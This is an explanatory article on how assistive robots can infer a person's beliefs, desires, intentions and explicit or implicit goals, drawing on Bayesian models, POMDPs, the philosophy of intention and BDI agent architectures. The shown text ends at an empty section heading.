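# Explicit and implicit goals in human-robot interaction: reasoning about what people want as well as what they believe

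## The problem of helping someone whose mind you cannot see

Human-robot interaction is the study of how people and robots work together and how engineers should design robots to do so. Much of it concerns assistance. A home robot or software assistant has to choose actions that serve a particular person, who seldom tells it everything it needs to know. She states some goals outright and leaves the helper to infer others from what she does. She may also be wrong about the world, for instance about where something is, and a helper that simply joins in with her movements will then repeat her mistake. The helper therefore has to estimate what she believes, what she wants and what she intends to do, none of which it can observe directly.

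### A kitchen scene

Ana keeps tea, coffee and cleaning cloths in cupboard A. While she is out, her flatmate moves only the tea to cupboard B. A household robot sees this. Ana comes back and walks towards A. The robot could bring her the tea, tell her where it is, ask what she is looking for, or stay silent.

If Ana wants tea and thinks it is still in cupboard A, she is about to open the wrong door and start searching, and the robot can save her the trouble. If she wants coffee, her false belief about the tea doesn't matter, and the robot would only get in her way by bringing it. If her flatmate has messaged her that the tea was moved, her walking towards A is good evidence that she wants something else, and the robot should leave her alone. Her immediate plans matter too. Ana may want tea and be wrong about where it is, but be on her way to fetch a cloth to wipe the table before she puts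 the kettle on. Telling her that the tea is in cupboard B would then be useful, but putting it on the wet table would not. In all these cases, the robot sees only that Ana is walking towards a cupboard.

Roboticists have tested similar scenes. Breazeal, Gray and Berlin (2009), in *An Embodied Cognition Approach to Mindreading Skills for Socially Intelligent Robots*, had an actor and a helper watch while an experimenter hid cookies in box A and chips in box B and sealed both. The actor left, the experimenter swapped the contents, and the actor returned and tried to open box A. The helper had a packet of each snack. Of the 20 people who played the helper, 14 handed over the cookies, three used gestures to show where things were, and three handed over the chips, which were actually in box A. The researchers' robot, Leonardo, opened a spare box of cookies by remote control. Without the remote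 control, it pointed to where the cookies were. It did nothing when the actor had gone to the correct box from the start.

Leonardo's task was easier than the kitchen robot's in one respect. Each box held one kind of snack, so once Leonardo had worked out what the actor believed, the actor's choice of box showed which snack he wanted. Ana thinks her cupboard holds three things, so she might want any of them when she opens it. Breazeal and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, but their system picked a single goal, and they left tracking the probabilities of several goals to future work.

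*Proactive Robotic Assistance via Theory of Mind* (2022) describes a kitchen in which Alice might want to make soup, which requires a bowl, or coffee, which does not. She puts the bowl in a cabinet and leaves, and Bob moves it to another cabinet. Once she takes out a can of soup, a humanoid robot called Pepper infers that she will look for the bowl in the old cabinet, and it either tells her the new location or moves the bowl back. The planning software also allowed an unhelpful solution in which Pepper tells Alice that the bowl is not where she left it and then moves it somewhere else. Alice and Pepper now agree that her plan will fail, so their beliefs no longer conflict, but she still has to hunt for the bowl. The researchers had to require that at least one plan for reaching her goal works and that she knows it does.

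Very young children seem to cope with a version of this problem. In *Eighteen-month-old infants show false belief understanding in an active helping paradigm* (Buttelmann, Carpenter and Tomasello, 2009), a man tugged at the lid of an empty box that had earlier held his toy. When he had seen the toy moved to a second box, 84 per cent of 18-month-olds went to the box he was tugging, as if he must want it open for some other reason. When he had not seen the move, 72 per cent went to the box with the toy in it. Only his belief about where the toy was differed between the two cases. These figures leave out infants who did not help or who helped only with a parent, and psychologists still dispute whether the rest were reasoning about his belief.

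The robot should also consider staying silent, which *MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) scores as a correct answer. In one of its simulated homes, a man called David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot should do nothing until his mistake stops him from finding the apple, then fetch it from the refrigerator. The robot in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments* (2026) lists the objects whose locations the person has wrong, and a language model picks out those relevant to her current activity. *GOMA* (2024), a method for deciding what to say to a partner, judges relevance by comparing the plan an agent would make on its present beliefs with the plan it would make after hearing the news. News about the tea changes Ana's plan only if she wants tea rather than coffee. All of these filters therefore need some idea of the person's goal. The robot could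 instead wait until Ana has opened A and looks puzzled. That would delay her by a few seconds, but waiting would do much more harm if the mistake involved a hot pan or a missed train.

### Theory of mind

For this, the robot needs theory of mind, the ability to attribute mental states to others and use them to explain and predict behaviour. Premack and Woodruff (1978) introduced the term in an article about chimpanzees. They called it a theory because nobody can observe mental states directly and because attributing them yields predictions.

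Premack and Woodruff's chimpanzee, Sarah, watched short films of a man struggling to reach bananas and then chose between two photographs, one of which showed a solution. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials. Premack and Woodruff took this to mean that she credited the man with a purpose and with knowledge of how to achieve it. They also suggested that she might have understood only what he wanted and picked what she would have done in his place, which they described as "a theory of mind restricted to purpose". The evidence from apes remained contentious, and Heyes (1998), in *Theory of mind in nonhuman primates*, judged that twenty years of such work had made no substantial progress. But a robot with a theory of mind restricted to purpose could make a real mistake when helping someone. It could know that Ana wants tea and still expect her to walk to B, because that is where the robot itself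 would go.

Premack later split the question into three parts, asking what the other individual wants, what he believes, and what he intends. *Theory of mind in non-verbal apes* (2001) reproduces the passage. Philosophers disagree about how these states relate to one another, but working definitions are enough to start with.

| Term | Working definition | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | A state that represents how the world is, with more or less confidence, and that is mistaken when the world is otherwise | Ana thinks the tea is in A |
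| Desire | A state that favours some outcome | Ana would rather have tea than coffee |
| Intention | A commitment to a course of action that settles what the agent will do and constrains further planning | Ana has settled on opening A first |
| Goal | An outcome that a person is currently acting to bring about | Ana is getting herself a cup of tea |

Robotics papers sometimes apply these words to the robot rather than the person. Zhang and colleagues developed their test scenes from those in *MindPower* (2025). In one *MindPower* scene, David leaves a mug on a table, Mia puts it in the dishwasher, and David returns and looks around. The model answer lists the robot's belief, its desire to help David find the mug, and its intention to fetch it. David's own goal is not listed separately but appears within the robot's belief that he is searching for the mug and its desire to help him find it.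 David has only looked around, so the answer depends mostly on that belief.

### The formal tools

In this literature, probability measures how strongly an agent believes something, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). A robot that assigns probability 0.8 to "Ana thinks the tea is in A" considers that statement four times as likely to be true as false.

Utility is a number for how much an agent favours an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose tea has a utility of 10 for Ana, and walking to a cupboard lowers her utility by 1. She has time to look in only one cupboard, and she thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the tea is in A and a 10 per cent chance that it is in B. Going to A has an expected utility for her of 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8, and going to B has 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0. The calculation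 uses the probabilities Ana believes, whatever the cupboards really contain, so a sensible person can confidently walk to the wrong one.

People do not always take the best action, even by their own lights. The noisy-rational choice rule, also called Boltzmann rationality, allows for this by making better actions more probable without making them certain:

$$P(a \mid b, u) = \frac{\exp(\beta \, \mathrm{EU}(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta \, \mathrm{EU}(a'))}$$

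Here *a* is an action, *b* is the person's beliefs, *u* is her utilities, and EU(*a*) is the action's expected utility given *b* and *u*. The sum runs over every action open to her. The parameter β sets how reliably she chooses well. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) explains that a person with β = 0 chooses at random, and that as β grows without limit, the rule puts all the probability on the best actions. With β = 0.25, Ana walks to A with probability 0.88 and to B with probability 0.12. With β = 1, she is almost certain to walk to A.

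*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) still treats the noisy-rational rule as the standard model of human decision-making. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives one justification for it. Suppose a person settles for good enough, so that on average she falls short of the best available reward by some fixed amount. Of all the patterns of choice that fit this description, the noisy-rational rule is the one that assumes least about her otherwise (the one with maximum entropy), and β falls as the shortfall grows.

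The rule can mislead when people make systematic errors. In the simulations of *Human irrationality* (2021), a learner that assumed noisy rationality by default inferred a person's rewards very poorly when she was short-sighted. It did much better when it assumed the right type of error, even if it had the degree wrong. But the 2022 study of rationality levels found that the rule can approximate many known biases if the learner estimates β from the person's behaviour, and that overestimating β is especially harmful. A robot that overestimates β would treat all of Ana's steps as deliberate, even those she takes while distracted by a phone call. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that a better account of people's errors would not be enough, because no utility function fully captures what motivates them.

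The choice rule runs from mental states to actions, and the robot needs to go the other way. Bayes' rule does this. It says how to revise the probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing evidence *e*:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\, P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose Ana has said that she wants tea, and the robot gives a probability of 0.8 to her still thinking it is in A and 0.2 to her having heard about the move. If she still thinks it is in A, she walks towards A with probability 0.88. If she has heard, and is now 90 per cent sure that it is in B, she walks towards A with probability 0.12. The products are 0.704 and 0.024, so after seeing her set off towards A, the robot should be about 97 per cent confident that she has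 the location wrong. What her walk reveals about her belief depends on what she wants. If she had said that she wanted coffee, she would be equally likely to walk towards A under either hypothesis, and the robot's probability would stay at 0.8.

The robot can also use expected utility to choose its own action. Let *p* be the probability that Ana wants the tea now and is looking for it in the wrong place. These values are made up and measure the benefit to Ana compared with the robot staying silent. Telling her is worth 5 if she needs to know and −1 if she does not. Bringing the tea is worth 8 in the first case and −6 in the second. Asking subtracts 2 because she has to stop and answer, but the robot then brings the tea only if she wants it, so asking is worth 6 or −2.

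| *p* | Stay silent | Tell her | Ask | Bring the tea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0** | −0.4 | −1.2 | −4.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | **0.8** | 0.4 | −1.8 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 2.6 | **2.8** | 2.4 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 4.4 | 5.2 | **6.6** |

Each of the four options is best in at least one row (in bold), even though the kitchen stays the same and only the robot's estimate of Ana's mind changes. Other values would move the boundaries. For a person who hates interruptions, for example, silence would be best over a wider range.

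The table covers a single decision, but in practice the robot can act, watch and act again. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, models decisions made over time by an agent that cannot see the full state of the world. It consists of the possible states and actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, the probability of each observation the agent may receive, and a reward at each step. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The agent keeps a probability for each possible state, updates these by Bayes' rule after every observation, and chooses actions to maximize the total reward it expects over time.

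In the kitchen, the state includes the contents of the cupboards, Ana's position, and what Ana believes and wants. The robot has seen the cupboards and can see where she is standing, but it cannot see what she believes or wants. Asking Ana a question doesn't move anything in the kitchen, but it can be worthwhile for the observation it provides, as can pausing for a second to see which shelf she reaches for.

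Ana faces a POMDP of her own, because she cannot see into a cupboard until she opens it. Researchers who want to infer mental states from behaviour often use a POMDP this way, to model the person they are watching. In *Robot, Did You Read My Mind?*, Angelopoulos, Hellou and colleagues (2025) credit earlier work of this kind with recognising that an observer has to infer goals and beliefs at the same time.

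## How beliefs, desires and intentions differ

The choice rule and Bayes' rule use Ana's probabilities and utilities, but neither has a symbol for what she has settled on doing. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a gap. Some think intention is a separate state, and others think the right combination of beliefs and desires already amounts to an intention. Much of the argument concerns what would make a person give up each state.

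### Direction of fit

Elizabeth Anscombe, a British philosopher, gave the standard illustration in her book *Intention* (1957). A man goes round a town with a shopping list, and a detective follows him, writing down everything he buys. The two lists may match word for word. But suppose both say "butter" and the man bought margarine. The detective should correct his list. It would be absurd for the shopper to correct his, because the shopper's mistake was in what he bought. Anscombe describes this mistake as "not one of judgment but of performance" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention*, 2009).

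Philosophers call this contrast direction of fit. A belief should match the world, so if Ana thinks the tea is in cupboard A and it isn't, her belief is wrong. A desire is satisfied when the world matches it. Ana's desire for tea isn't wrong just because her cup is empty, and filling the cup would satisfy it.

Anscombe's shopper has an intention as well as a desire. John Searle, in *Intentionality* (1983), gave both states the same direction of fit, so direction of fit separates belief from desire and intention but does not separate those two from each other. *Practical reasoning* (Broome, 2002) makes a similar division, calling belief a "truth-taking" attitude and intention a "truth-making" one. Searle added that an intention is carried out only if it causes the action. If Ana wants the kettle on and intends to put it on herself, but her flatmate does it first, her desire is satisfied but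 her intention isn't carried out. This requirement is disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts a man's intention to skip breakfast as fulfilled even though he skipped it because he forgot.

Saying that a belief "should" match the world tells us how to assess it. Michael Smith instead described what beliefs and desires do. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), he proposed that a belief that *p* tends to disappear when the person perceives that *p* is false, while a desire that *p* tends to survive that perception and dispose her to make *p* true. When Ana opens A and finds no tea, she stops believing that it is there but still wants tea, so she tries B.

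Lloyd Humberstone (1992) asked what "perceives" means in this definition. If perceiving that *p* is false includes believing that it is false, Smith has used belief to define belief. If it means only that *p* looks false, the definition fails in ordinary cases, since a straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight. David Sobel and David Copp (2001) objected that people keep some beliefs despite contrary evidence and lose some desires when they are disappointed. For example, a supporter may stop caring about a match once her team is losing. Smith can answer that he was describing tendencies, which allow exceptions, but this does not remove the circularity, so his account works better as a list of typical signs of belief and desire than as a definition.

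### Can a belief move anyone by itself?

According to the Humean theory of motivation, named after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, every action needs both a desire and a belief. Ana won't go to the cupboard for tea unless she wants some and believes it is there. The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave the theory its best-known modern form in 1963. He said that a person acts for a reason when she favours actions of a certain kind, believes that her action is of that kind, and acts because of that attitude and belief.

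Smith argued for the theory in three steps. Acting for a reason means having a goal, having a goal means being in a state that the world has to fit, and any such state is a desire. It follows that nobody acts for a reason without a desire.

In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), Thomas Nagel had already questioned how much this would establish. Suppose Ana doesn't feel like tea now but buys some because she believes she will want it tomorrow. A Humean will say that she has a present desire to satisfy her future wants. Nagel could agree, but he thought that attributing this desire to her might add nothing to the fact that her belief about tomorrow moved her. Other critics have suggested that some mental states, nicknamed "besires", have both directions of fit. For example, a person's conviction that she ought to help a friend might also be her motivation to help him. Smith replied that someone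 who is depressed may remain convinced that she ought to help but feel no inclination to do it, which suggests that conviction and motivation are separate states even when they occur together.

A different way to do without desires is to say that wanting something just is believing that it would be good. David Lewis argued against this in *Desire as Belief* (1988) and in a second paper in 1996, using the mathematics of decision theory. In its simplest form, the proposal is

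$$V(A) = P(G_A)$$

where *V*(*A*) is how strongly a person desires that *A* be true, and *P*(*G<sub>A</sub>*) is the probability she gives to the statement that *A* would be good. Good outcomes count as 1 and others as 0.

For example, suppose Ana gives "I will drink tea tonight" a probability of 1/2, gives "tea tonight would be good" a probability of 1/2, and treats the two as independent. Each of the four combinations then has probability 1/4. The strength of her desire is the average value of the cases in which she drinks tea, which is 1/2, so it equals her belief that tea would be good. Now she learns only that at least one of the two statements is true. This rules out the case in which both are false and leaves three cases with probability 1/3 each. Tea would be good in two of them, so her belief that it would be good rises to 2/3. But the two cases in which she drinks tea are still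 equally likely, so her desire stays at 1/2. Lewis proved that, except in trivial cases, there is always something a person could learn that would make the two numbers differ if she updates by Bayes' rule.

Defenders of the proposal have mostly changed the equation or the decision theory:

- Huw Price (1989) replaced *P*(*G<sub>A</sub>*) with the probability that *A* would be good given that *A* happens. In the example, this is 1/2 both before and after the news. Lewis accepted that this version is consistent, but he thought it described people who necessarily desire certain things, which is a different claim from saying that desires are beliefs.
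- John Broome (1991) let goodness come in degrees and matched desire to expected goodness, which decision theory allows.
- Alex Byrne and Alan Hájek (1997) pointed out that Lewis used a theory that values an act by what is likely given that one performs it. They argued that his proof does not go through in causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about.
- Hájek and Philip Pettit (2004) suggested that "*A* would be good" may express a different proposition once the person's beliefs have changed.

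Lewis's result therefore rules out the simple equation but still allows closer ties between desires and judgements of value. It means that nobody can replace Ana's utilities just by adding "tea would be good" to her possible beliefs.

### Bratman's case for a third state

The philosopher Michael Bratman argued that beliefs and desires leave out something important, because people also decide ahead of time what to do. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) calls us "planning creatures". Bratman (1987) developed this idea into a planning theory, which treats intentions as parts of plans that are usually incomplete. For example, Ana can decide in the morning to make soup for dinner and choose which soup after she has seen what is in the shop.

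Bratman's first premise is that intentions control conduct, while desires only influence it. *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything* (Sinhababu, 2013) rejects the planning theory but quotes one of Bratman's examples. A man wants to go to the Tanner library at noon more than he wants to do anything else. At noon he may still be wondering whether to go to a concert. But if he intends to go to the library, he has stopped wondering, and he sets off at noon unless something prevents him.

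Second, people do not normally reconsider an intention, such as going to the library, unless they learn something new. Third, they have to work out how to carry it out. Someone who has decided to take a bus to the library has to look at the timetable and pick one. Bratman contrasts this with a marathon runner who expects to wear down her sneakers. She doesn't look for ways to wear them down, which is a sign that she does not intend to.

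The fourth premise is that a person's intentions should be consistent with one another and with her beliefs, so that she could carry out all of them if her beliefs were true. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way. Bratman can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today, even though he knows there isn't time for both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

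These features help people with limited time get things done by letting them decide before they are rushed or tempted, and rely on their later selves and on one another. Bratman concluded that intentions are distinct states because ordinary desires do not play this role. But a suitable combination of desires and beliefs might play it, even if a desire alone cannot.

Another question is why anyone should stick to an intention. If deciding to do something gave a person a new reason to do it, a bad decision could help to justify itself. Such a reason would also be too weak, since a person who intends to catch a train has to find a way to the station or give up on the train. Bratman originally answered that people who keep their intentions consistent and follow through on the means get more of what they want in the long run. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a habit can be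 worth having in general and still lead someone wrong on a particular occasion. Bratman later adopted Broome's suggestion that the requirement to follow through on the means only forbids intending an end and believing that some means is necessary while not intending that means. A person can satisfy it by adopting the means or by dropping the end.

### Three test cases

The simplest test of whether intentions differ from desires is a choice between two equally good options. Ana has two identical boxes of tea and wants only one cup. Her beliefs and desires don't favour either box, yet she can settle on the left one, and from then on she reaches for it and ignores the other. She has formed an intention, but how much she likes either box does not seem to have changed.

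Davidson later identified an intention with an unconditional judgement that an action is desirable. Bratman objected that this account cannot handle choices between equally good options. Suppose Ana has to choose between two boxes that she considers equally good. If the judgement means that the left box is better than the right, she cannot make it, so she could never choose. If it means only that the left box is no worse than the right, she can make the same judgement about the right box. She would then intend to use each box while knowing that she will use only one.

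Bratman's second case, which Di Nucci quotes at length in *Strategic Bombing, Causal Beliefs, and Double Effect*, is about two bomber pilots. Terror Bomber plans to terrorize the enemy population by bombing a school and killing the children in it. Strategic Bomber plans to destroy a munitions plant. He knows that the bombing will also destroy the school next door and kill the children, and after worrying about this he decides to go ahead. Both pilots want to weaken the enemy and both expect to kill the children, but only Terror Bomber intends to kill them.

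The features of intention explain the difference. If the school is evacuated the night before, Terror Bomber has to find other victims or another plan, while Strategic Bomber can carry on and will presumably be relieved. Bratman denied that Strategic Bomber intends to kill the children, but not that he kills them intentionally. On his view, classifying an action as intentional does not always reveal the plan behind it.

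Di Nucci thinks the example leaves out too much. Both pilots may believe that killing the children and destroying the plant would each weaken the enemy. They then share their motive and their beliefs about what causes what, so it is unclear why they intend different things. He compares this to choosing between equally good options, except that no decent person would treat these two as equal. Alternatively, only Terror Bomber may believe that killing children would work, in which case the difference between the pilots starts with a belief. The second reading gives little support to treating intention as a third state, separate from belief and desire. The first reading does support this, but only if the pilots' other desires, such as a wish to spare children, are also the same.

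In his third case, Bratman imagines playing two difficult video games at once, one with each hand. In each he guides a missile towards a target, and he doubts that he will hit either target. The games are linked so that both shut down if he is about to hit both targets at the same time. He knows that he can hit target 1 or target 2 but not both, and there is a reward for hitting either. Playing both games gives him a better chance of hitting one, so he tries for both, and he hits target 1 through skill.

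The player seems to have hit target 1 intentionally. He wanted to hit it, he was watching it and adjusting his aim, and he stopped when he saw that he had hit it. According to what Bratman calls the Simple View, doing something intentionally always requires an intention to do that very thing, so the player must have intended to hit target 1. He was trying just as hard for target 2, so he must have intended to hit that as well. But he knew that he could not hit both, so his intentions would have been inconsistent with his beliefs, making him irrational. Since playing both games was sensible, Bratman concludes that the Simple View is false. The player may have intended only to try for each target.

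The example is an argument against the Simple View, and only indirectly against reducing intention to belief and desire. Hugh McCann (1991) instead concluded from it that the player does intend to hit both targets, and that a good enough reason can outweigh the demand for consistency. This avoids positing many extra states that resemble intentions, but it weakens the fourth premise. If intentions can sometimes reasonably conflict, as desires can, consistency does less to distinguish the two. On either view, someone watching the game can't assume that a person who is trying hard to do something has built the rest of her plans around it.

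### The reply from belief and desire

Davidson's 1963 account did not treat intention as a separate state. On that account, saying that Ana opened the cupboard with the intention of getting tea redescribes her action in terms of what she favoured and believed. Davidson gave this up because people can intend things they have not begun to do. A reviewer may intend to write about a book he has not yet opened, so there is no action to redescribe.

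Later reductionists look for the intention in how the person's beliefs and desires are arranged. On Sinhababu's account, it is enough for intending an outcome that three conditions hold:

1. The person desires the outcome.
2. She believes that a certain situation will arise and that doing a certain thing in it would make the outcome more likely.
3. If she came to believe that the situation had arisen, the desire and the belief would cause her to start doing it, without further practical reasoning.

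In the morning, Ana can therefore intend to have tea at six. She wants tea, expects to be home at six, and thinks opening A will help her get some. At six, she will go to A without reconsidering.

Sinhababu then goes through Bratman's premises. A desire alone may not control conduct, but a desire combined with a belief about means does. Thinking about means needs no special state either, because desires already direct attention to whatever might satisfy them. He also thinks it needs little explanation that people rarely reconsider their intentions, since they rarely reconsider their beliefs without a prompt. And sometimes they reconsider an intention without learning anything new. In one example, Susie has resolved to leave Robert and knows exactly how he will plead with her. When he does, seeing and hearing him strengthens her desire to stay, and she changes her mind. Fluctuating desires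 would also explain why someone walking to the bar switches between vodka and tequila, two drinks she likes about equally.

Consistency is harder to explain, and Sinhababu explains it by what people believe about their own future actions. Suppose Mike doesn't want to go to the library now but believes that at noon he will want to go and will go. He won't make other plans for noon, for the same reason that someone who expects to be in Paris tomorrow won't plan to have lunch in Rome that day. Most people who intend to do something believe they will do it, and this belief rules out conflicting plans.

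This explanation is hard to reconcile with one of Bratman's examples. Bratman intends to stop at a bookstore on his way home, but he knows that he becomes absent-minded on his bicycle, and he doesn't believe that he will remember. He still shouldn't arrange to be somewhere else at that time. If only a belief that he will stop could rule out other plans, it is hard to see what rules them out here. Sinhababu's account also relies heavily on its third condition, that the person act without further practical reasoning, which is close to saying that she has settled the matter. His account may show that intentions are made of desires and beliefs, but it does not show that we could tell from a list of her desires and beliefs which matters she has settled.

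Some philosophers deny that intending is a mental state. Followers of Anscombe such as Michael Thompson hold that a person who intends to go to the zoo on Thursday is, in a thin sense, already on the way there. *Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both their view and the planning theory. It holds that acting with an intention is either doing the thing intentionally or failing at it in a particular way, and that success and failure share no underlying state of intention.

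### Agents built with intentions

Sinhababu makes his claim only about human beings, and he accepts that engineers could build machines whose intentions are not made of beliefs and desires. By the time he wrote, computer scientists had been working on such designs for more than twenty years. A program that reconsiders all its options after every step may never finish anything, but if it never reconsiders, it will carry on with plans that have stopped making sense. Bratman's theory suggested a compromise, which he, David Israel and Martha Pollack described in 1988. In their design, an agent's existing plans filter out incompatible options before the agent spends time evaluating them. An override lets the agent still consider an unusually good option that conflicts with its plans.

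Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, in *Intention Is Choice with Commitment* (1990), defined commitment in logic. An agent has a persistent goal that *p* when it has chosen that *p* will be true later, it believes that *p* is false now, and it will not drop the goal until it believes either that *p* is true or that *p* will never be true. If Ana had a persistent goal of having tea, she would keep looking until she had some or concluded that there was none. Cohen and Levesque called this kind of commitment fanatical, and they added a version in which the agent can also drop the goal when it believes the reason for it no longer holds. If Ana wants tea only because a friend is visiting, she can stop looking when the friend cancels. They defined an intention to act as a persistent goal of having done the action while believing, just before acting, that one was about to do it, so doing it by accident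 does not fulfil the intention.

The definition also gives the right result for the bombers. In Cohen and Levesque's logic, an agent's goals include whatever it regards as inevitable, so the children's deaths count among Strategic Bomber's goals in a weak sense. But they are not a persistent goal, because he would drop the goal at once if he learned that the school would be empty, even though the deaths had neither happened nor become impossible.

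Anand Rao and Michael Georgeff (1991) built a logic in which belief, desire and intention are three separate attitudes. The logic represents each attitude as a set of possible worlds in which time branches into different futures, and rules connect the sets. They used it to compare policies for giving up an intention. A blindly committed agent keeps its intention until it believes it has succeeded. A single-minded agent also gives up when it believes success is no longer possible. An open-minded agent keeps the intention only as long as it has the corresponding goal.

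Their later paper *BDI Agents: From Theory to Practice* (1995) described a loop that a program can run:

1. List the plans that could respond to recent events.
2. Choose among them.
3. Add the chosen plans to the agent's intentions.
4. Carry out the next step.
5. Take in new events.
6. Drop any intentions that have succeeded or become impossible, and start again.

A programmer normally writes the plans in advance, and the agent chooses between them. How often the agent should reconsider depends on its surroundings. Kinny and Georgeff (1991) tested this in a simulated world where opportunities appeared and vanished. Agents that finished each plan before reconsidering did better than agents that reconsidered after every step when the world changed slowly, but worse when it changed quickly.

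These architectures give an agent its own beliefs, desires and intentions but do not infer anyone else's. This is true even of the robot in Gomez, Sridharan and Riley's *Towards a Theory of Intentions for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2019), which is meant to help people. The robot has to move two books to the library and can carry only one at a time. If it delivers the first and then sees that the second is already there, it should abandon the rest of its plan. The robot persists with its intentions, acts on them without delay, and checks whether its plan will still achieve its goal. In their experiments, this made it more reliable and more efficient than a version without the theory. But it represents the person who moved the second book only as a possible outside cause of an unexpected observation, so it can infer that someone moved the book but not what that person wanted it for. Gomez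 and colleagues also criticize earlier belief-desire-intention systems for failing to learn from experience and for making it hard to reason explicitly about goals.

The philosophical work suggests how beliefs, desires and intentions each tend to change, and therefore what a helper could predict if it knew one of them. How to infer another person's plan, and whether a helper should represent her intention separately from her beliefs and desires, are separate questions. In the table, Ana wants tea, thinks it is in cupboard A, and intends to open A.

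| State | New evidence | A blocked route | A better offer | What it lets a helper predict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Changes to fit. If Ana sees that A has no tea, she stops thinking it is there. | If A is locked, she learns that it is locked but still thinks the tea is inside. | If a friend offers her cocoa, she learns that there is cocoa. Her belief about the tea stays the same. | Where she will look, and what will surprise her |
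| Desire | Usually survives the news that it is unsatisfied. She still wants tea. | Usually survives. She would still like tea even if she cannot get it. | Can remain alongside a stronger desire. She may want both tea and cocoa. | What she would welcome, and what she would choose if her options changed |
| Intention | Tends to survive unless she learns that the plan has succeeded, cannot succeed or no longer has a point. | Sends her looking for another means, such as the key, unless she gives up the end. | Tends to hold, unless the offer is good enough to make her reconsider. | What she will do next, and which options she has stopped considering |

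## What makes a goal explicit or implicit

A person's goal is explicit if she has stated it to the helper and implicit if she has not. If Ana says "I'm making tea", the robot no longer has to work out from her movements which of the three things in the cupboard she wants. The same goal can be explicit for one helper and implicit for another. If Ana tells her flatmate about the tea but not the robot, the robot still has to infer her goal, however clear it is to her.

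### Four kinds of implicit goal

An instruction can leave out its purpose. If Ana says "pass me the kettle", she has told the robot what to do but not that she wants hot water. A robot that knows the purpose can bring a saucepan when the kettle is broken. Sometimes the robot needs to know the purpose to understand the instruction. *Infer Human's Intentions Before Following Natural Language Instructions* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a woman who has been putting books into a box and asks, "Could you pass that from the sofa?" A robot that has watched her can guess that she wants all the books in the box and is asking for a book.

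A person may also say nothing and show a goal only in her behaviour. Ana does this when she walks to the cupboard, and so does David when he looks around for his mug in the MindPower scene.

A standing constraint is something the person wants all along and never thinks to mention. When Ana asks the robot to clear the counter, she doesn't add that it shouldn't break the vase. Leahy and Siu (2024), in *Tell Me What You Want (What You Really, Really Want)*, give the example of fetching something "without waking the baby". Most people would keep quiet near a sleeping baby without being told. Leahy and Siu note that these expectations mostly concern how to reach a goal. Strictly speaking, Ana's wish for an intact vase is a desire rather than a goal, because she isn't acting to bring it about. It limits which ways of clearing the counter she would accept.

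Finally, a person may have a wish she has not yet formulated. Ana comes home cold and would be glad of some tea, but she hasn't thought of it. She is not acting on this wish either, so it is at most a desire, and she may only start to want tea when someone offers it.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine the robot asking her.

| Kind | In the kitchen | The robot's evidence | If the robot asked |
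|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose behind an instruction | Ana asks for the kettle because she wants hot water | Her words, and what she was doing before | She would answer at once |
| Goal shown only in behaviour | She walks to the cupboard to get tea | Her movements | She would answer at once |
| Standing constraint | She wants the vase to stay in one piece | The state of the room, and what most people want | She would say "of course" |
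| Wish not yet formulated | She would enjoy some tea | Her habits | She would have to think about it |

### Other things called implicit

Researchers also speak of implicit communication, which concerns how someone conveys a message. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) studies a robot and a person whose paths cross. The robot communicates implicitly when it slows down to let her go first, because she has to read its meaning from the context. It communicates explicitly when it sends a vibration to a device she is wearing and she already knows what the vibration means. In the paper's user study, people found a robot that planned both kinds of signal easier to understand than one that only avoided collisions, and they trusted it more.

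A goal can be explicit while the communication about it is implicit, or the reverse. If Ana announces that she is making tea and then glances at the kettle, the glance is implicit communication about an explicit goal. If she instead says "pass me the kettle", her communication is explicit but her purpose is implicit.

People sometimes say that a machine has an implicit goal. For example, a simple vacuum cleaner that turns whenever it bumps into something will eventually cover the whole floor, although nothing in its program represents a clean floor. Calling a clean floor its implicit goal is a way of describing the machine, whereas Ana's implicit goals are facts about her.

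### Borderline cases

Suppose Ana says "I'm freezing" while the robot stands by an open window. She has stated how she feels, but the robot still has to infer that she wants the window shut. So her goal is implicit, even though she has given a strong hint.

Pointing is harder to classify. If Ana and the robot have agreed that pointing at something means "bring me that", then pointing is equivalent to saying it. Without such an agreement, the robot has to interpret the gesture.

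If Ana's flatmate tells the robot that Ana wants tea, the goal is still implicit because Ana has not stated it herself, and the flatmate could be wrong or speaking without her permission. The goal is also implicit if Ana mentioned last week that she usually has tea at six, because the robot has to infer that she wants it today. But if she told the robot to bring her tea at six every day, her goal is explicit until she withdraws the instruction.

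Some instructions leave out background knowledge rather than a goal. Leahy and Siu note that someone who is asked for milk will look in the refrigerator. A robot that searches the bookshelf instead knows what the user wants but not where people keep milk.

A goal that a person explicitly states to the robot may also differ from what they want. Ana may say "tea" when she means coffee, or change her mind on the way to the cupboard.

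### Statements as evidence

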